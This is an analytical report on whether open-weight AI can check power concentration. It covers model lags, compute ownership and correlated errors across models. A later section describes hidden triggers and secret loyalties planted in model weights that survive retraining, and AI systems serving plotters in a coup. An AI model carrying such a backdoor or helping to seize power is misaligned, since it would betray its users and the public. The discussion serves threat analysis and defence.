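The most obvious danger is that the leader uses its better AI to improve AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, less than a year away. Progress could still run into obstacles, and METR says the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

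An invented example shows how such a feedback loop would change the value of a fixed lag. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, and a follower makes the same progress four months later. The leader's advantage is a factor of 2.2 at the start, about 5 after a year, about 14 after 15 months and 30 after 16 months, although the follower is still four months behind. The formula gives infinity at 18 months, so something would have to slow progress before then. Real followers might do worse, because their research would depend on weaker AI, or better, if the leader's ideas leaked or the leader hit an obstacle first.

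Even a leader with a large advantage has to win before the follower catches up, so the length of the contest also matters. An attack that disabled a rival's data centres might be over in a day, and a coup in a few days. A follower that needed four more months to get the right defence would be too late to stop either.

War production is much slower. Suppose two countries have equal factories, and one starts building a new kind of drone four months before the other. Six months after it starts, it has three times as many drones as the other country. After two years, it has only 1.2 times as many, and the lead in AI has almost stopped mattering. This assumes that the follower has equal factories, which few users of open models do, and that output stays steady. If robots built more robot factories, production would double repeatedly, and the early start would continue to matter.

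A follower can also be safe despite being behind if its defences are good enough. A country whose nuclear weapons would survive a first strike can deter an attacker with better AI, and a court does not need the best model to recognise an unlawful order. Assuming that defences are good enough is riskier in computer security. Defenders may not discover they were wrong until somebody has a better model, as when Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. A lead of months is probably most dangerous in this field, because the leader can find and quickly exploit weaknesses that others do not know they have.

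People who fear misuse more than dominance see the lag as what AISI calls preparation time, which is similar to Toner's adaptation buffer. A longer lag would help defenders but make the closed developers harder to counterbalance.

### Who keeps publishing the weights

The lag stays short only if someone keeps releasing strong open models, and a few Chinese companies now release most of them. CAISI noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese developers were building models at the open-weight frontier. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have produced most of this year's leading open models.

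The best American open model on December 3 was Amazon's Ergo, which had come out two days before and was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count. Without the Chinese models, the lag would have been almost six months instead of three. At the current doubling time, the leader's advantage would have been a factor of about 3.1 instead of 1.8.

Reliance on China also means that the lag depends on the progress of Chinese AI as a whole. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

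Several companies that built their reputation on open models have kept later ones closed. By Epoch's measure, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a time in 2024, but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 with hosted access only. Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen models but withheld those of Qwen3-Max in September 2025. Bloomberg reported that Qwen4-Max, another flagship, also launched without public weights in November 2026. If open releases mainly help a company that is behind to win users, it has less reason to continue them once it catches up. The lag might then never close for long, because the companies most able to close it would also gain the most from selling access.

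Financial pressure may lead others to do the same. CAISI records that Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025 and that by July 2026 investors valued the company at $65 billion, about 600 times as much. To justify that valuation, it will have to earn far more, and one obvious way is to charge for its best model. Safety concerns could also lead developers to withhold models. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. By October, Epoch was counting it as the best open-weight model in hacking, so Z.ai apparently only delayed releasing the weights.

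Some companies are keeping their models open. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of its launch, even though the model was by then near the top of the public rankings. Amazon's Ergo adds a large American company to the suppliers of open models. The French developer Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. With suppliers in three countries, open releases are less likely to stop completely. But the American and French suppliers would have to get closer to the frontier before they could replace the Chinese leaders, and none of these companies has to publish its next model.

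### What would settle the matter

The most useful missing number is how far open models trail developers' internal models. Developers could record when an internal model first reaches a given score and publish the date six months later, when it would reveal little to competitors. An evaluator with inside access, such as METR, could check the records. The tests would have to be private and cover the skills most likely to decide a conflict, especially hacking and AI research.

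Dividing that lag by the leader's doubling time gives the number of doublings the follower is behind. The current public figures, a lag of four months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, give about 1.1. If the number stayed near one when measured against internal models, even as AI research accelerated, supporters of wide access would have good evidence that followers can keep up. If it rose to three or four, the leader could handle tasks eight to 16 times as long as the follower could, and open models would be a weak check on anyone who could use that advantage quickly.

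A simpler test is how long an open model takes to match what Mythos Preview could do in April 2026, on tests the open model's developer has not seen. AISI measured a four-month lag, but against models that predate Mythos Preview's jump in capability. If an open model matched Mythos Preview after a similar lag, it would be much harder to argue that open models keep up only when progress is ordinary.

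## Who has the computing power to use what is released

Even if an open-weight model matched the best closed model, the people who downloaded it could do very different amounts of work with it, depending on how much compute they had. A newspaper running one copy might need a week to read a leaked archive that a company running 100,000 copies could read in minutes. Compute also limits how many times a user can retry a task, and repeated attempts could make up for Kimi K3's low success rate in the simulated network attack.

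### What it takes to run Kimi K3

The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, in a format that uses four bits for each. Eight bits make a byte, so the weights take up

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill ten of these chips almost exactly. The real file is somewhat larger, partly because the format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, puts it at about 1.56 terabytes, which needs 12 chips. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and these chips usually come in servers of eight. A practical minimum is therefore two servers, or 16 chips. At the early-2025 price of about $25,000 a chip, that is $400,000 before paying for the servers or electricity.

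In theory, a gaming computer could run Kimi K3, but very slowly. The model is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts that work on different pieces of text. For each token (a word or part of a word), it uses only about 104 billion of its weights, which take up 52 gigabytes. The computer could store the whole model on a drive and read in the parts as needed. If the drive read ten gigabytes a second, each token would take about five seconds. A 2,000-token answer would take almost three hours, and a job of a million tokens would take two months.

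The table below compares four owners. The university's and the state's budgets are invented. The last row uses Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it (H100-equivalents). The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has more memory, so the table counts each H100-equivalent as one H200.

| Owner | Chips | Copies of Kimi K3 at full speed |
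|---|---|---|
| Household with a gaming computer | 1 | 0 |
| University that spends $8 million on chips | 320 | 20 |
| Mid-sized state that spends $400 million on chips | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 109,000 |

One copy can serve many people at once, so 20 copies might be plenty for a university's staff. Differences in the number of copies matter more when owners compete at the same task, such as finding flaws in each other's software. Even with the same model, the state has less than a hundredth of the company's capacity.

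The household can still use Kimi K3 by paying a company to run it, which Thunder Compute calls the practical path. This is hosted access again, but it gives customers more choice than a closed model does, because a customer refused by one host can look for another that runs the same model. However, all hosts need chips, and few hosts own a large number of them.

### What extra copies can do

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) applies the same reasoning to countries. It estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. With equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to put several defenders against every Chinese attacker and still outnumber China elsewhere. The ratio could be even higher for the compute left after research. If China had one unit of compute and spent half of it on research,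 the United States could match that half-unit from its nine and have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

Extra compute also speeds up research, but less than proportionally, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack suggests that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. This speedup is close to the square root of 3.5, and if the square-root pattern held for much larger gaps, an owner with 100 times the compute would do research about ten times as fast. In the earlier model of a leader and a follower, publishing the leader's weights would therefore close today's gap, but the follower would still grow more slowly.

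A single copy is still useful. A clinic that writes its medical notes with an open model gains nothing from another 100,000 copies. But the case for wide access depends on actors who can resist a consolidator, and for them, how much compute they have relative to the consolidator could matter as much as the quality of their model.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, some of which develop competing models. This year Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to its rival SpaceX.

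Use is less concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI estimates that these five developers used the most compute in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
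| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five developers' total is equivalent to about 6.1 million H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, but chips take months to install, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running. The five developers therefore probably used a little under half of the running total. Smaller developers and people running open models used some of the rest, which is encouraging for supporters of wide access. However, the same large companies used much of it for jobs such as choosing what people see on Instagram, and they could switch it to other work.

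OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power is also growing faster than everyone else's. OpenAI's has roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20% of the world's computing power and keep growing at those rates have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The example shows how quickly today's spare capacity could disappear, though it is deliberately naive, because companies that already use most of the world's chips cannot keep outgrowing the supply.

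The gap between countries is just as wide. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling equipment on satellite images and worked out how much heat it could remove, and so how much power the computers could use. They then inferred from Huawei's sales figures which chips filled the buildings. They estimate the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even the top of the interval would be only about 12%.

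Horinger now has about as much computing power as the world's largest AI data centre had in August 2024, which was 80,000 H100-equivalents. That record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Better chips will not quickly close the gap either. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

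One data centre doesn't show how much computing power a whole country has, and Chinese companies also rent computers abroad and use smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly two million, only slightly more than OpenAI alone used. If the country that publishes most of the leading open models has so little compute, most other states probably have far less.

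### Cheaper use and cheaper training

Falling costs could still spread AI. The cost of a job is the rent for an hour of chip time multiplied by the hours the job takes. Better models and software reduce the hours, and competition between hosting companies keeps their profits low. This helps explain why AISI found DeepSeek's open model so much cheaper to run than Anthropic's closed one.

AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, but Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting them rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause. If better software halved the hours a job needed while rents rose by 30%, the job would still cost 35% less. Small users would save money, but less than if they were not bidding against the largest developers for the same chips.

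Smaller models avoid the memory problem, but those that fit on a consumer graphics chip can be up to a year behind the frontier. At the current doubling time for task length, a model a full year behind can complete tasks only about a tenth as long as those a frontier model can. A household could do a great deal with last year's best model, including much ordinary office work, but it would be poorly placed to defend itself against this year's.

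Training also takes less computing power than many people had assumed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure, adds that the figure includes post-training.

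Assuming that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40% of that capacity, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs 2.9 million chip-days. The university in the table would take 25 years and the mid-sized state about six months. Horinger could finish in 36 days, and OpenAI could finish in 40 hours if it used all the computing power it had at the end of 2025. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour for each chip, the run would cost about $210 million, which dozens of governments could pay.

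But they would be paying only for the final run. Developers first have to work out what to train and how, and in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI. Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could do about 110 runs of this size in a year. The state could do two, so it would need to copy a method that someone else had already tested. The disclosure also covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

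People without a data centre might try to train a model together on scattered machines. On the same assumptions, if a gaming chip had a fifth of an H100's speed and lost half of that to slow connections, about 160,000 of them could complete the run in six months. The connections are the main difficulty, because machines have to keep exchanging the adjustments they make to the weights during training. For a model of 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which takes more than four hours on a home connection of 100 megabits a second. Volunteers could reduce the traffic by compressing the adjustments or letting each machine work alone for longer. But no home chip could hold such a model, so they would also have to divide it between machines, which creates more traffic.

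Governments can avoid much of this difficulty by building better connections between data centres. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a network that opened in December 2025 and links 40 cities with tens of thousands of miles of optical fibre. The network is reportedly 98% as efficient as a single data centre, though the source is a company blog. If that figure is accurate, scattered training may do more to help governments combine their own data centres than to help volunteers compete with governments.

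### Efficiency helps both sides

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper training does not necessarily spread power. Better algorithms and chips let more people afford any given capability, which the paper calls the access effect. They also let everyone get a better model for the same money, which it calls the performance effect. The largest investor therefore reaches each new capability first, and has moved on to something better by the time a second investor can afford it.

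A simple calculation shows how the two effects fit together. Suppose the leader has *L* chips and the follower *S*, both numbers stay fixed, and efficiency multiplies what every chip can achieve by *k* each year. Once the leader can train a certain model, the follower has to wait

*t* = ln(*L*/*S*) / ln *k*

years to do the same. If the leader has 100 times as many chips and efficiency triples each year, the wait is 4.2 years. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, the wait is only two years. But the leader still has 100 times the follower's effective compute in both cases. Faster progress brings old capabilities to the follower sooner and does nothing to reduce the ratio between them.

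The ratio might grow. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a mixture of experts makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient, which multiplies the larger run's effective advantage by about 3.6. Open weights partly make up for this, because someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the benefit of large-scale training without paying for it, though they still have to pay to run the model.

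Events since 2023 fit both halves of the argument. On access, a mid-sized state could now afford to train some of the models that advance the frontier. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that methods developed since are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer using those methods could now match it with about 10²⁶ operations.

The largest developers have used their savings to build better models and have kept buying chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold each year since 2010, and that industry had outpaced governments and universities. Anthropic also has stronger models than it has released. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published charts of its models' progress since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 机器之心 reports that the charts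 include three unreleased models, and that the one from November is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

However, the owner with the most compute does not always lead. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, yet it produced Mythos Preview the following April. Meta had about a million H100-equivalents and was still trying to catch up. Skill and good ideas can evidently overcome a modest disadvantage in chips. There is much less evidence that they can overcome a hundredfold disadvantage, since Anthropic had more than a million H100-equivalents.

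### Figures that would show dispersal winning

So far, old capabilities are spreading while ownership of compute is becoming more concentrated. Cheaper models alone would not show that dispersal was outpacing concentration, because they would also be expected under the performance effect. Better evidence would be if the five largest owners' share of compute fell from 71% to below its early 2024 level of 63%, or if OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share stayed under 20% while they kept releasing the best models.

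A more direct measure would combine the price of chips with the quality of the models that run on them. Each year, someone could compare how much work a $400 million budget could get from the best open-weight model with how much the leading company could get from its own best model. In the example above, the state has about one copy for every 109 of OpenAI's, before allowing for any difference in quality. If the amount of work the state could get rose relative to the company's for several years in a row, followers would be gaining the capacity to resist as well as better tools. For training, the equivalent test is how soon after the leader builds a model a state with 16,000 chips could build an equal one without distilling the leader's.

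Better records of small owners would also help. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* places a significant minority of the world's compute in its "Other" category, which excludes the largest cloud companies, the frontier developers and China. Growth in this category would mean little for wide access if a few new cloud companies accounted for most of it, but much more if hundreds of universities, hospitals and small states owned the chips.

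## Whether users of the same few models are independent of each other

Even if hundreds of universities, hospitals and small states owned enough chips, most of them would probably run the same few models. A million users of five models might provide a million separate checks on a would-be ruler, or only five. Researchers call it a monoculture when many decisions rely on the same few models and so can go wrong together. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety.

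Users of the same few models can fail to be independent in three ways. They may share errors, for example if every model misses the same accounting fraud. They may come to share opinions, because they all ask the same models what to think. Or they may share a controller, someone who can switch off every copy of a model at once or has hidden the same instruction in all of them.

### How many judgements a crowd is worth

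Suppose *N* people each estimate something, their errors all have the same variance *σ*², and the errors of any two people have correlation *ρ*. The average of their estimates then has variance *σ*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*. The average of *n* fully independent estimates has variance *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

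With 1,000 users, *n* is about 91 if *ρ* is 0.01 and about 10 if *ρ* is 0.1. Adding more users soon adds little to *n*, because *n* can never exceed 1/*ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.1, even a million users are equivalent to only about 10 independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%, while nine equally accurate independent voters would have reached about 94%. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten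 people would be worth four to six independent votes, so people are not fully independent either.

The same arithmetic gives a rough answer for the million users. Suppose they divide evenly among five models and copy whatever their model produces. Two users picked at random have a one in five chance of sharing a model. If different models' errors are unrelated, the average correlation between users' errors is 0.2, and the million users are equivalent to five independent ones. If different models' errors correlate at 0.39, the average rises to 0.51, and the million are equivalent to about two. But few people copy everything. With the same correlation between models, if only a tenth of the variation in users' errors came from their models and the rest was independent, the million would be equivalent to about 20 independent users. If only a hundredth did, they would be equivalent to about 195.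 The equivalent number of independent users therefore depends much more on how closely people follow their models than on how many people there are.

The formula treats every pair of users as equally correlated, although people who share a model or an employer will be more correlated than strangers. For Kohli's nine models, a method without this assumption gave almost the same answer. The formula also gives a general's judgement the same weight as a student's. Finally, it describes the quality of an average of many judgements, but some checks on power need only one success, such as one auditor who finds a secret loyalty.

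Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the average correlation also does not determine how often everybody fails at once. Suppose three advisers are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. Two different cases fit that description, each with four equally likely outcomes. In the first, either all three are right or exactly two are wrong, so they never all fail together. In the second, either all three are wrong or exactly one is, so they all fail together a quarter of the time.

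Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The rate at which all models fail together matters more than the average to someone planning to seize power, because a single blind spot shared by every defender may be enough.

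### The same mistakes

Sharing a tool can make decisions worse even when nobody attacks it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own reviewer or with a more accurate algorithm that both can use. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, and the firm that hires second takes the next name on it. Its own reviewer would have given it an independent opinion of the remaining candidates. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people if neither used it.

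The loss can be very small. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm, and human reviewers rank the best one first 57% of the time while the algorithm does so 60% of the time. In the Mallows model, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Under that model, both firms choose the algorithm, and the total value of their hires falls from 2.483 to 2.472. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in a related hiring market. The mechanism could matter more outside hiring. For example, two newspapers that search leaked files with the same tool may find the same story and both overlook a scandal.

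Using different models would solve this problem only if they made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but the more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

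Kim and colleagues also had models screen real résumés for up to 20 simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of these rejections may be deserved, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other firms to try.

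The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy produces. In another experiment, nine models marked the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and accuracy did not fully explain the difference. A citizen who uses one company's AI to check a government system built on another company's may therefore get a more favourable report than the system deserves.

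Studies from 2026 find similar patterns in other tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme cases. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, asking all three models is equivalent to getting 1.2 independent opinions, compared with about 1.9 to 2.5 for three people.

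But there is a serious dispute about what such correlations mean, since models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data of the kind that Kim and colleagues had used, but estimated how difficult each question was. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. The challenge is notable because Garg and Raghavan had each co-written one of the main papers on monoculture.

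Jo and colleagues also show why their result is inconclusive. They had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared unrelated, because any question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. The similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared once other companies' models were added. If nearly all models resemble each other, this method could miss the monoculture it is meant to measure, and they cannot tell whether that has happened.

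Kohli's data partly avoid this circularity, because they measure difficulty by how much people disagreed about each item. This difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel and truly independent voters, so the shared errors are probably real, at least for judging sentences. The cause of shared errors matters less for defence than for finding a remedy. If every model misses a certain kind of fraud, plotters can use it whether the models were trained alike or the fraud is hard to spot. More varied models would help only with mistakes that come from similar training.

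Some pairs of models look independent, but only on some tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found that most deviated in very similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. Yet a different pair of Claude and Gemini models was the most alike of all the pairs on Kohli's panel, at 0.60. Someone choosing a second model as a safeguard would therefore have to test the pair on the task in question.

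### The same opinions

Many political questions have no correct answer, so shared errors cannot show whether AI makes people think alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 70 models to 100 open-ended questions, with each model answering each question 50 times. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. On average, answers from different models were 71% to 82% similar. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

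*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this evidence is much weaker than it looks. Answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so they score as similar even if they contain different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with clearly different ideas passed the original study's 80% threshold. That study's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. In the new tests, 80.5% of 750 answers compared time to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tried, and changing the instructions made the answers more diverse. Nobody gave the same questions to a comparable group of people, who might also have thought of rivers.

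Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the policy questionnaire that Swiss election candidates fill in. The leading models from 19 families agreed with each other more (92.3%) than politicians within a single party do (88.6%). He then gave leading models the official booklets for 48 real referendums and asked them to vote. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision on 47 of them, while Grok voted no on 45, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. A model's political position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. Models that seem to share opinions may therefore give very different advice on a concrete decision, and questionnaire answers are poor evidence of what would happen in a crisis.

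The models' opinions make users less independent of each other only if users adopt them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen. A person tells an AI system what they believe, the system learns from it, and the system later repeats the belief to the person, who takes it for independent confirmation. The person becomes more confident, the system learns from that too, and the cycle repeats. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that beliefs become dominant and hard to change, which is narrower than permanent control of the future.

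In their mathematical model, one AI system advises a group of users who do not talk to each other. Each user also keeps making observations, which alone would eventually lead them to the truth. Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI system gives to each user's belief and *λ*₂ the weight each user gives to the system's. If the number of users multiplied by *λ*₁*λ*₂ is greater than 1, the group becomes ever more certain of something false. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1. A million users would not necessarily go wrong, though, because people and developers may give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

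Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority on four political and social topics, and the group converged on an extreme view each time. However, one small language model played all 100 people and the authority, and it was instructed how far the people should trust the authority, so the simulation is weak evidence about real users.

The researchers also analysed about 838,000 real conversations between 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas declined among GPT-4 users but increased among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards when new versions arrived, which would fit the feedback loop. But when the researchers followed the most active individuals, only two of their six measures showed a statistically significant decline. They call the evidence preliminary, and the increases in variety suggest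 that people also use AI to explore ideas they would not otherwise have met.

Models may narrow what people hear about as well as what they believe. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites a study of 27 models whose answers contained a smaller range of claims than basic web searches did. If citizens stopped searching for themselves, an inconvenient fact might go unnoticed without anyone censoring it.

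### One switch or one hidden instruction

A shared controller is harder to detect, because users may behave independently until the day the controller acts. Customers of a hosted model can disagree about everything and still lose it in the same hour, as happened when two Claude models went offline worldwide in June. Measuring the correlation between customers' behavior the day before would not have exposed this shared dependence. Someone could likewise give a model a secret loyalty, a danger Davidson and his colleagues describe in their work on coups, without changing its ordinary answers.

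Davidson told AXRP that plotters might be able to seize power if 10% of AI systems secretly served them and the other 90% did nothing during a confusing constitutional crisis. He draws on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that a military coup succeeds once soldiers expect it to. Plotters therefore try to capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. If most officers and officials asked the same few AI assistants what was happening, controlling those assistants might serve the same purpose.

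People who download a model can keep using it if the provider shuts off access, but they may inherit whatever its developer put into the weights. Retraining corrects the outputs that the new examples show to be wrong and may leave much of the rest unchanged. Kim and colleagues found that when one of Meta's Llama models and a related model that can also read images were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

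A hidden instruction might survive for the same reason. Suppose a base model favours a certain politician, but only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. If a clinic retrains the model on medical notes, the notes probably won't contain the phrase, so the training wouldn't correct the behaviour. Distillation, which trains a new model on the old one's answers, might pass on less, since those answers may never include the behaviour that the phrase triggers. But if the old model slightly favoured the politician in all its answers, the new model could learn to do so too.

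There may therefore be fewer independent models than brands on the market. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although they knew of no public statement connecting the two. Switching from one to the other would have given users almost no added diversity.

Asking a model questions is a poor way to find a hidden instruction. If four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 trigger it, there are 10¹⁶ possible phrases, and a tester checking a million a second would need more than 300 years to try them all. People who download a model can also examine the weights, which customers of a hosted model cannot do. But they usually lack the training data, and access to that data decided the outcome of the auditing experiment that Davidson and his colleagues cite. The auditors also knew there was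 something to find, and they did not face a developer with years to hide it.

### Users who keep their own aims

One argument for counting millions of users as separate checks on power is that they want different things. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer may use the same model, but they ask it for opposite arguments. A mistake about the law could mislead both of them, but they would still want different verdicts. Likewise, an opposition party and a ministry remain rivals even if they use the same software. Most of the studies above measure what models produce, but a check on power also depends on people's motives, courage and personal experience.

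There is some evidence that people keep their own judgement. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The human forecasts moved towards what the models later predicted, but they also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for this he found no significant influence from AI. The test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it measured. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to follow the models' predictions. People who know less about a subject might follow them more readily.

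Spiro also found that people's errors from before ChatGPT existed resembled the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Five subject areas is a very small sample, but the result suggests that models learned some of their errors from people. If so, replacing human advice with AI would reduce independence less than the models' similarity implies, because the people who wrote the training data already shared many of the same mistakes.

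Users can also make their models more different from one another. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), a mathematical study of how people write with AI, finds that shared models can reduce diversity to low levels, while personalised models and writers' own preferences can preserve it. With open weights, users can retrain the model itself. A trade union could train one on its own archives and legal victories, and no provider could undo the changes. Retraining works best against faults the union knows about and is much less useful against those nobody has noticed. It will become more difficult if *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) is right in its untested prediction that a model's preferences get harder to reverse as it grows more capable.

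Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that having many different models may keep society from slipping into a single way of thinking. He adds that if the accusations of distillation are true, open models depend heavily on work that closed developers paid for. Distillation would also make open models less independent of closed ones, since a model trained on a closed model's answers is likely to learn some of its mistakes.

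### A refusal in every copy

Uniformity could protect people if every copy of a model refused to help anyone seize power. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have needed. If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, its refusal could replace theirs. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse even when the request comes from Anthropic.

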